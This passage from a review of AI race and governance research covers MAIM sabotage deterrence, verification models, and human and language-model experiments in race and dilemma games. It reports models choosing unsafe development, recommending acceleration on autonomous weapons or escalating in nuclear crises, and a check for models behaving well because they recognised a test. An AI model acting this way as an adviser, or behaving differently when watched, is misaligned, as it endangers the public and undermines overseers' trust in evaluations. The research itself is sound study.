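Models with users capture only part of the public's influence, because users and voters have different powers. A user who declines a product avoids any harm it does to its users and deprives the developer of a little revenue, but is still exposed if someone else's system causes a catastrophe. Users also cannot decline a system that a company runs only internally or sells only to an army. Voters can replace the government that sets the rules, including those for systems not sold to the public. They can also act on behalf of people who have never used AI.

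A user has more reason than a voter to become informed, because one person can stop using a product today and get the full benefit of having chosen well. In the media model, it was worth giving up 0.05 to avoid a possible loss of 0.8. *AI risk and the rational voter* argues that voters know little about policy because a single vote rarely matters, and that they might fail to prevent a catastrophe even though preventing it is in everyone's interest. If one vote had a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, even a voter with 10,000 at stake would be justified in giving up only 0.01 to become informed.

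Users and voters also differ by country, because people all over the world use American AI systems but only Americans vote for the government that regulates the developers. In a race between a democracy and a one-party state, elections constrain only the democracy.

The same person is often both a user and a voter, and the two roles can conflict. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as people come to rely on AI at work and at home, the downsides of restraint will become easier to see and public support for it may fall. A user who would lose too much by declining a product may also vote against limits on it. Job losses and misuse could instead increase support for limits. The paper suggests that an agreement to stop developing more powerful systems should ideally let people keep using existing ones, so that voters could support it without giving up tools they depend on.

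## Theory: threats, sabotage and verification between states

In the earlier two-state models, a government could choose only how fast to develop its own AI. In practice, governments can also interfere with a rival's programme by hacking it or bombing its data centres, and they can send inspectors to check on it. A state that is falling behind therefore has options other than catching up or accepting defeat.

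### A game that ends in sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the United States and China in a series of increasingly complicated games. The first is a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it.

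A small version with invented numbers shows what this result requires. Suppose each country grows by 6 if nobody interferes, and sabotage takes 1 from the saboteur's growth and 3 from the victim's. A government that cared only about its own growth would never do it. If it also values each point of lead as much as *v* points of growth, it gets 5 + 2*v* from sabotaging a peaceful rival, compared with 6 from leaving it alone. Sabotage therefore pays when *v* is more than one-half, and the same threshold applies if the rival is already a saboteur. With *v* at 1, the table is:

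| | B: leaves A alone | B: sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
| **A: leaves B alone** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **A: sabotages B** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce. In the small version, they would make a lead more valuable. If *v* rises to 3, a lone saboteur gets 11, and the gain from breaking the peace rises from 1 to 5.

Root finds that repeating the game also makes the rivalry worse, although repetition usually helps cooperation. In the small version, the grim trigger can sustain peace if the chance of another round is at least 20 per cent when *v* is 1, or 56 per cent when *v* is 3. But repetition can do harm if leads last. If *v* is 3 and one unanswered act of sabotage puts a country 2 points ahead for good, it gets 8 in every later round of mutual sabotage, more than the 6 it got from peace. Retaliation then no longer deters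 it, and sabotage becomes more attractive the more rounds the country expects.

Root next adds pre-emptive strikes, which give a government that fears an attack a reason to attack first. If peace is worth 6, striking first is worth 2 and suffering a strike is worth −10, a government that sees more than a 25 per cent chance of an attack does better to strike first, even though it would much rather have peace.

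Only the last version includes a possible basis for cooperation, which Root finds in dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. In the small version, adding a shared loss that both countries avoid only by leaving each other alone makes peace stable if the loss exceeds 2*v* − 1. This threshold is 1 when *v* is 1 and 5 when *v* is 3, so wonder weapons make cooperation harder here too. The result assumes that sabotage does not reduce the danger. If sabotage delayed a reckless project, the shared risk could become a reason for it.

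### Stopping a project before it succeeds

Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation. Tan compares it with an AGI race by asking how much a government would have to gain from a nuclear first strike to attempt one. If the strike disarms the enemy with probability π, retaliation would do damage *D* and the attack itself costs *I*, the gain must exceed

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With π at 0.9 and *I* at 1, the threshold rises from 12 when *D* is 100 to 112 when *D* is 1,000, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In Tan's model of the AGI race, the winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate. A threat can therefore deter the winner only if the rival can carry it out before the project is complete.

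Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a threat of this kind, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower every other state, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close to building it. If each state expects this, none will try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), stress that this threat relies on pre-emption, and a state can expect sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

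According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Each must also believe that the other is willing to carry out sabotage. An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact.

Suppose state A is deciding whether to race. State B would notice with probability 0.8, and its sabotage would then stop the project with probability 0.7, so A's chance of being stopped is 0.56. A's payoff is 10 if it succeeds, −2 if it fails and 3 if both states hold back. Racing has an expected payoff of 0.44 × 10 − 0.56 × 2 = 3.28, which is more than 3, so A races. If B's sabotage worked with probability 0.9, the expected payoff of racing would be only 1.36 and A would hold back.

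B also has to want to carry out the threat. If B would lose 10 from A's success, sabotage that works 70 per cent of the time prevents an average loss of 7. If B would lose 100 in a war, it will sabotage A's project only if it thinks the chance of starting a war is below 7 per cent. The methods most likely to stop a project, such as missile strikes, are also the most likely to start a war.

### What critics dispute

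Critics doubt that a rival could tell when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at the point where thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis replies that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that progress from there might be too fast to stop. *Refining MAIM* is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

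Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that vague threats can deter, citing American generals' warnings of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. But a state can stay well short of such a cyberattack, whereas a state whose companies automate a little more of their research each month can't stay well short of a vague red line without giving up ordinary progress.

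Inspections would make the line clearer, and MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can threaten to punish it. Espionage may provide a starting point, but only if it can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

Sabotage may also be ineffective. If a training run is corrupted, its developers can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are hard to hide underground because they are so large and hot, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

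Whether a delay is enough depends on what the saboteur wants. A saboteur six months behind could use a six-month delay to catch up and prevent its rival from gaining a decisive lead. The same delay would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI, since someone would still build the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that protection against cyberattacks would make the situation more dangerous, because only the threat of missile strikes would then remain.

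Even reliable sabotage might not deter a state from racing. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked. In the example above, if A would lose only the programme by failing and gain nothing by stopping, any chance of success would be a reason to race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a racing state would also have to spend heavily on defences, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. The objection is weaker if A's restraint also secures B's, because stopping then makes A somewhat safer. MAIM therefore works better as a way to enforce a mutual limit than as a threat that one side makes while continuing to race.

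Retaliation is the other main worry. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but also leave them unprepared for AI that escapes control. It also notes that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

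Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is fair if states would sabotage each other anyway, but MAIM also calls for choices that governments could decline to make. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists some that would support it, including putting data centres in remote places and not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would make a rival's cyberattacks more reliable, but it would also make theft easier.

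Delaney assumes the United States is in the lead and divides the prediction into three claims. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that America then backs down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. Raising each estimate by 10 points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by 10 points would give 15 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the most successful kind of deterrence, in which America holds back and China never has to attack.

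### Reassuring a rival

A leading state could also try to remove its rival's reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States might lower the risk of preventive war by convincing adversaries that it will not build AI that lets it dominate them. The reassurance only has to bring their fear below the level at which they would go to war, and keep it there until the strategic situation changes.

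An example with invented numbers shows when an act of restraint is convincing. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the leader wants domination, and will attack if that chance is above 25 per cent. The leader then accepts a limit on its most dangerous work. If a peaceful leader would always accept the limit and a domineering one would do so 40 per cent of the time, the rival's estimate falls to 0.16/0.76, or 21 per cent, and it does not attack. If a domineering leader would accept the limit 60 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to 29 per cent, and the rival attacks. A useful signal must therefore be hard for a domineering state to copy. Promises about how a state will use superintelligence fail this test because, as Delaney notes, little could make the state keep them once it was dominant.

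### How likely detection has to be

An agreement can work without trust if cheating is risky enough. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree on early warning signs at which both would slow down, and make violations detectable and costly enough that compliance is rational. The calculation is short. If cheating brings a gain *g*, detection brings a penalty *F*, and inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, restraint is stable when

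*p* × *F* > *g*.

In the first table of the opening section, a government gained 2 by racing against a rival that held back. To deter this, the chance of detection must be above 40 per cent if the penalty is 5, and above 20 per cent if it is 10. If the penalty is less than 2, even certain detection is not enough.

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests an unusual way to raise *F*. If the world publicly agreed that future AI should punish anyone who built it in violation of an agreement, violators might have to fear their own AI. This would not deter a government confident that its AI would obey it.

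If the danger is great enough, *g* is negative and no penalty is needed. Suppose losing control of superintelligence is nine times as bad as winning is good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates that building it alone is then worse than a mutual pause if the chance of losing control exceeds 10 per cent. Each government would still want verification, to be sure that its rival had reached the same conclusion.

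Inspectors also have incentives. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the standard equilibrium of the inspection game, in which a larger penalty does not reduce cheating because inspectors respond by checking less often, like the rewarded regulators in the previous section. An agreement can avoid this by fixing the number of inspections in advance.

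*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the detection rate of the weakest check, because a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations at declared data centres but only 25 per cent at secret ones, the chance of detection is about 25 per cent, not the average of the two rates.

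*Who's Driving?* (Young 2025) models states and companies that face random audits. Each audit detects cheating 80 per cent of the time, so if inspectors audit half of the players in each round, the overall chance of detection is 40 per cent. In the repeated version of the opening section's first table, the grim trigger required at least a 50 per cent chance of another round. With these audits, the required chance rises to 56 per cent if inspectors audit everyone and 71 per cent if they audit half.

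Young also gives conditions under which everyone cooperates permanently, but the proof sketch uses a theorem for perfect monitoring, which contradicts the 80 per cent assumption. The choice between cooperating and defecting does not appear in the payoff equations, so they do not show what a cheat gains or loses. Young also puts an upper limit on the probability of cheating:

1 / (1 + audit frequency × penalty × time to the next agreed milestone).

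If these are 1, 3 and 3, the limit is 10 per cent. Young supports this formula with an intuition rather than a derivation. The formula's treatment of time is questionable because it implies that longer gaps between milestones make cheating less likely, although they also give a secret project more time.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how time affects a verified pause. Under the pause, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and the other does not respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If the second finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

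Cheating therefore gains 0.7, and timely detection takes 2.2 from the cheat's payoff, so the required detection probability is 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to detect cheating, because the follower would need that long to catch up. An average of 0.032 findings a month is enough to reach the required probability in that time.

In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate of findings. At the start, this reduction is 0.86, which leaves each country with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that began later could catch up faster.

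| Months into the pause | Time to detect cheating | Payoff from the pause after monitoring | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, although neither country's AI has improved. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last until month 31.8, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the pause can't begin. A verified commitment to equal safety research extends the pause to month 25.5. If the two countries have equal computing power, a country six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause is impossible at the original monitoring cost.

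A 32 per cent chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but an attempt would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that success rate to 5 per cent, each country would have to spend 6.7 on monitoring at the start, when it would be willing to spend at most 1.5. The pause therefore depends on the rival calculating correctly and having the payoffs Gan assumes.

These payoffs are illustrative, and some conclusions depend heavily on them. In the main example, the follower benefits from overtaking the paused leader even if the leader later finishes first, as it does in Gan's simulation after the scheduled restart. Greater danger can also make the threat to restart less believable. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than race. Safety research makes its threat believable after 6.1 months,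 but the pause is then sustainable only until month 10.4.

### Scenarios in prose

Other researchers describe how a race or an agreement might unfold without building a formal game model. A scenario without an agreement can assume that access to the best AI outweighs every other source of national power. In that scenario, the leader's advantage keeps growing once AI automates AI research, and the race has three possible endings: one state dominates the rest, humans lose control, or a state that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader.

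Smaller countries could side with a superpower, but their patron would have to win, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. Even if each of those had a 60 per cent chance, all three would happen only about one time in five. If they did, the smaller country would still depend on its patron's goodwill.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They make AI research public, allow inspectors to count chips and audit data centres, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. Dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and the countries deliberately keep their computing power vulnerable to one another, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The plan is a recommendation, but its account of what would follow from the agreement is meant as a prediction.

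Gan's model helps show how much the vulnerable computing power might contribute. Suppose a country that detects cheating can destroy the cheat's chips and leave it with 0 instead of 1.0. The required chance of detection falls from 32 to 22 per cent, and the pause can last until about month 31 instead of month 19. This works only if the victim would rather destroy the chips than restart its own programme, which again depends on the risk of war. Even then, the pause would be much shorter than the plan's five years. Freezing the stock of chips would help more, because growth in computing power is what shortens the time to respond in the model.

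A written scenario can include middle powers, dozens of companies and a sequence of events that would make a game unmanageable. Writing out each step can also expose practical problems that a payoff table hides, which is why the AI Futures Project chose the format. But readers can't change one assumption and recalculate the ending. A scenario can also seem more probable as it gains detail, even though each added step makes the whole less likely. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is only about 33 per cent.

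Visibility also has opposite effects in the two scenarios. Without an agreement, seeing that the leader is close to lasting dominance can convince a rival to attack before it is too late. In *Plan A*, openness sustains the agreement because a rival that sees compliance has less reason to attack. A government that opens its laboratories before slowing development could therefore provoke the attack it hoped to prevent.

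## Experiments with human and AI players

The models in the previous sections show what follows from a set of payoffs. Experimenters can test part of that reasoning by setting the payoffs, paying people accordingly and recording what they choose.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. They paired the participants and told each one to act for a company in a race for technological supremacy. 340 people finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a test on the rules. Players received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

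In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. The payoffs per round, in points worth 2 pence each, were:

| | Rival: Safe | Rival: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2.0, 2.0 |

The structure comes from *To regulate or not* (2019), an evolutionary model of an AI race. Two companies share 4 points a round in proportion to their speed. A safe company advances 1 step and loses 1 point to its precautions, while an unsafe one advances 1.5 steps and loses nothing. An unsafe company with a safe rival therefore gets 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 points, and the rival gets 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. Each company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, and both get more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so a single round is a deadlock in the game-theoretic sense.

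The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. A winner or tied winner could then lose everything. The probability of this was a cap multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a cap of 60 per cent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. A player that came second always kept its points from the rounds.

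Fernández Domingos and Han ran the race with caps of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If players could only pick one action for the whole race, their expected payoffs would be:

| Cap | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 per cent the game is still a deadlock. At 60 and 90 per cent it is a coordination game, because each player does best by matching the other's choice of Safe or Unsafe.

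But players can change their action from round to round, which undermines the strategy of always choosing Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe in the other eight rounds beats an always-safe rival by half a step. Even with a cap of 90 per cent, that player's chance of losing everything is only 10 per cent, and the expected payoff is 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han therefore compared four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. With caps of 10 and 60 per cent, both players play Unsafe in every round in every equilibrium. With a cap of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium has both players open with Safe and then copy. Against an unsafe rival, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and avoids the final gamble, earning 16.6 points in nine rounds, compared with 6.8 for a player who races and stays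 level with the rival.

The 90 per cent prediction depends on limiting players to the short list of strategies. Suppose a rival starts with Safe and then copies the player's previous move. If the player chooses Unsafe in the fifth round and Safe in every other round, there is a one-in-five chance that the race ends before the rival can respond, and the player's expected payoff rises from 59 to about 61. Mutual safety is therefore not an equilibrium if players can use any strategy, and a player who departs from it may be calculating well.

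### What people did

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time with a cap of 10 per cent, and 56 per cent with caps of 60 and 90 per cent. The evolutionary version of the theory predicts 99, 98 and 2 per cent for the three caps respectively. People were more careful than predicted when the risk was low or moderate, and far more reckless when it was high.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypothesis that people would be safer with a cap of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent, but the difference was practically zero. They also measured players' attitudes to risk by asking each player to pick one of six gambles. They had expected these attitudes to predict who would choose Unsafe, but found no relationship.

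The only evidence that the size of the risk mattered is the higher rate of Unsafe choices in the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later. This evidence is weak because about 69 per cent of the players they analysed in that version were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The cap has no significant effect in regressions that allow for nationality and for the influence of paired players on each other.

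The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but this result is barely significant in one regression and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Choosing Unsafe also puts a player ahead, so these data can't cleanly separate the effect of position from the effect of the habits that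 led to it. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these analyses were exploratory and do not establish causes.

The evolutionary model can reproduce the human averages, but only with a lot of noise. In the best-fitting version, when a player compares its strategy with one that earns 50 points more, it switches to the better one only 62 per cent of the time, and chance alone would give 50 per cent. That much randomness pulls every prediction towards an even mix of Safe and Unsafe, so the close fit is weak support for the theory.

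### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han then joined a larger team that had AI systems play the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), each of seven language models played 30 races against a copy of itself, producing 60 sequences of choices per model to compare with 340 human ones. Five of the seven were small or fast versions of their makers' models.

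In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5, 54 for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 for three Gemini models. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also published the rate of Unsafe choices at each cap:

| Players | Cap 10% | Cap 60% | Cap 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
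| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of the five came close to the predicted collapse of Unsafe play at 90 per cent, although the Gemini models played more safely as the cap rose.

Claude Opus 5 had the clearest policy. It chose Unsafe almost every time at 10 per cent and almost never at 90 per cent, and its average of 33 per cent suggests that it nearly always chose Safe at 60 per cent too. This policy makes sense in the simplified table above if a player expects its rival to reason the same way. That expectation would have been correct here, because the rival was a copy of the same model. The races do not show how Claude Opus 5 would play against an opponent that reasoned differently.

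To measure how varied the play was, Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. An AI model can also match the human average for different reasons. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move accounted for only 7 per cent of the weight in a statistical model of its choices, compared with 48 per cent for people.

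Instructions also had a large effect. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of very risk-averse, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and an expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. Presenting the same game through a different story changed its rate of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points. The stronger models may have done better, but Pham and colleagues do not report the same test for them.

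Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using the two smallest OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time as the number of companies rose, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent, so extra companies had no consistent effect. These races are a poor test of the theoretical result that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous, because the companies still shared only 4 points a round. If all of them chose Safe, each got 0.33 points with three companies, nothing with four and −0.2 with five. Adding a company therefore lowered the payoff from safety as well as increasing the number of competitors.

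In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described a risk-taking executive, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 per cent) than when leading (63 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because reckless players tend to become leaders, a problem that also affects the human data.

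### Dilemmas told as stories

Points and steps have little in common with real decisions about AI. *GT-HARMBENCH*, by Cobben and colleagues, presents dilemmas as stories with people and consequences. The researchers matched the 604 strategic risks described in the opening section with standard games, which gave 1,816 pairings. GPT-5.1 wrote a story for each pairing, with two possible actions and a payoff for every outcome, and then graded the stories for realism and for fit with the intended game. The 1,535 stories that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both became the benchmark. As a check, two people sorted 30 of them by game without seeing the payoffs, and agreed with each other on 26.

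In one story, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating.

Cobben and colleagues asked 15 models to advise both sides and counted how often the models recommended the action that would give the two sides the highest total payoff. Across all the stories, the models recommended it 61 per cent of the time.

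| Game | Stories | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 2% | Claude Opus 4.5, 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | Qwen3 8B, 36% | Claude Opus 4.5, 92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 20% | Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B, 85% |

Cobben and colleagues count any other recommendation as a failure, but game theory predicts this "failure" in a prisoner's dilemma. With an average of 47 per cent, the models cooperated much more than self-interested players would. The stag hunt result is more worrying because the models often recommended the safer action, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium there and better for both sides.

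The models cooperated less when the prompts looked more like game theory. Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories reduced socially beneficial choices in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by an average of 10.6 points. When the prompt contained only a prisoner's dilemma table and no story, the models chose the self-interested action 91 per cent of the time. Cobben and colleagues conclude that context leads models to consider wider consequences. The models may instead have defected because a bare table resembles textbook problems, in which defection is the correct answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

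They also tried to improve the outcomes by adding text that described an institution, such as a binding contract, a side payment or a trusted mediator. Across six models, the mediator had the largest effect, raising the share of socially beneficial choices by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62 per cent. Part of that gain may come from the models' tendency to follow instructions, since the mediator recommends an action to each side.

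Contracts raised the share by only 3 points, and they did harm in chicken. Models often pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way, and the share of games in which both sides pressed ahead rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with non-binding messages. The opening section described how reassurance backfires in chicken in this way.

### Models as regulators, developers and users

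*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* tested the three-party game from *Trust AI Regulation?* with two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In each game, three copies of one model played a user, a developer and a regulator without talking to each other.

In the theory, regulators stop enforcing unless someone rewards them. In single-round games, GPT-4o often enforced the rules when playing a regulator, and did so more often when the reward for catching an offender was larger, but it mostly declined to adopt AI when playing a user. When users could make their trust depend on the regulator's record, GPT-4o moved towards adoption, safe development and enforcement. It showed this tendency whether enforcement was cheap, as the theory predicts, or expensive, where the theory predicts collapse.

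Conditional trust had the opposite effect on Mistral Large. Its users stopped adopting, its developers built unsafe systems and its regulators stopped enforcing. The models also differed when they played ten rounds. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and then became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's players fell at first and later recovered. If replacing one language model with another reverses the effect of a policy, a government can't use the simulation to predict what the policy would do.

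The researchers acknowledge this, and compare choosing a language model to choosing which population to sample for a human experiment. They also argue that the game was too new and unusual for the models to have learned standard answers to it from their training text. But they think that texts about real regulators and developers influenced the results, and suggest that the models may have absorbed a general mistrust of institutions. They present this as a hypothesis for later work to test.

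### What carries over to governments

The race experiment with human players differs most from the theory in who bears the risk. In Abraham and colleagues' model of two countries, acceleration by either one harms both. In the experiment, a reckless winner could ruin only itself, and coming second was a way to stay safe. The results therefore can't show whether a shared danger makes mutual restraint stable or whether, as Tan argues, the danger stops mattering once a race is under way. Fernández Domingos and Han reply that making the risk private let them isolate individual incentives. They recommend that later experiments add monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

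The stakes were also tiny. Choosing Unsafe in a round earned a player an extra 1.4 points, worth just under 3 pence, and the prize for winning was £2. The players were strangers who couldn't talk, had no reputation to protect and had two minutes for each decision. A cabinet has advisers, months to deliberate, a history with its rival and an opposition ready to exploit mistakes. Some of these differences would probably make a government more restrained and others less, so the 56 per cent rate of Unsafe choices can't be used to estimate how often a government would race.

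The tendency to copy a rival's last move is more likely to hold outside the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han note that it is also common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, so it does not depend on the details of their race game. But both kinds of experiment study individuals, and a government's reply to a rival may result from bargaining between ministries.

Researchers can tell a language model that it is a head of state, but it is unclear whether this solves the problem of stakes and expertise. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a war game between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions, and the models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion or to decide directly. Those models are now old, but research on newer ones has not settled the question.

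In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. But in Cobben and colleagues' stories based on the game of chicken, which also describe brinkmanship, both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the socially beneficial action 91 per cent of the time. A researcher using either model to stand in for a head of state could conclude that leaders never back down or that they almost always do, depending on the exercise.

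Pham and colleagues accept that their models are no substitute for people, and use the human data only as a reference point. Cobben and colleagues defend simple games by arguing that a model's mistakes are easier to interpret without other complications. They also checked whether models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. They found signs of this in only 0.34 per cent of the written reasoning they sampled, though such reasoning may omit some of what affects a model's answer.

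The case for these experiments is stronger when they study the AI system itself. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* argues for testing AI systems with laboratory games because the payoffs are known and the results can be compared with decades of human results. If officials ask language models for advice, a model's recommendation matters whether or not a person would choose the same thing. A minister who put the autonomous weapons dilemma to two models could get opposite answers, and adding a table of payoffs to the question might change either answer.

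## Role-play exercises with policymakers and experts

Players in the laboratory race had two options in each round. A real government can also nationalise a company, hack a rival or propose a treaty, and no modeller can list every option in advance. In a role-play exercise, people take the parts of governments, companies and other organisations, say in their own words what they will do, and then respond to what the others did. A facilitator decides the results.

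In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) drew on Edward Parson's work to argue that role-play suits problems where the outcome depends on several parties, the options are poorly known and many large organisations may have to work together. AI policy is such a problem, and problems of this kind are also the hardest to describe in a payoff table.

### From free play to a board game

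Avin and colleagues described an early form of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to advanced AI that grew out of exercises in Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. By the time of the paper, they had run more than 30 events with 3 to 70 people. At first, players chose their own roles, from defence ministers to advocacy groups, and could try anything. This produced so many different scenarios that the designers struggled to identify patterns.

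They then used a fixed set of roles. In an eight-player version, teams of two played the Chinese government, the American government, Tencent and Alphabet. Each government team had a president and a defence chief, and each company team had a chief executive and the head of an AI laboratory. Some alliances formed between governments and companies. Others formed between individuals, such as the heads of AI laboratories, and a table with one row per organisation can't represent these.

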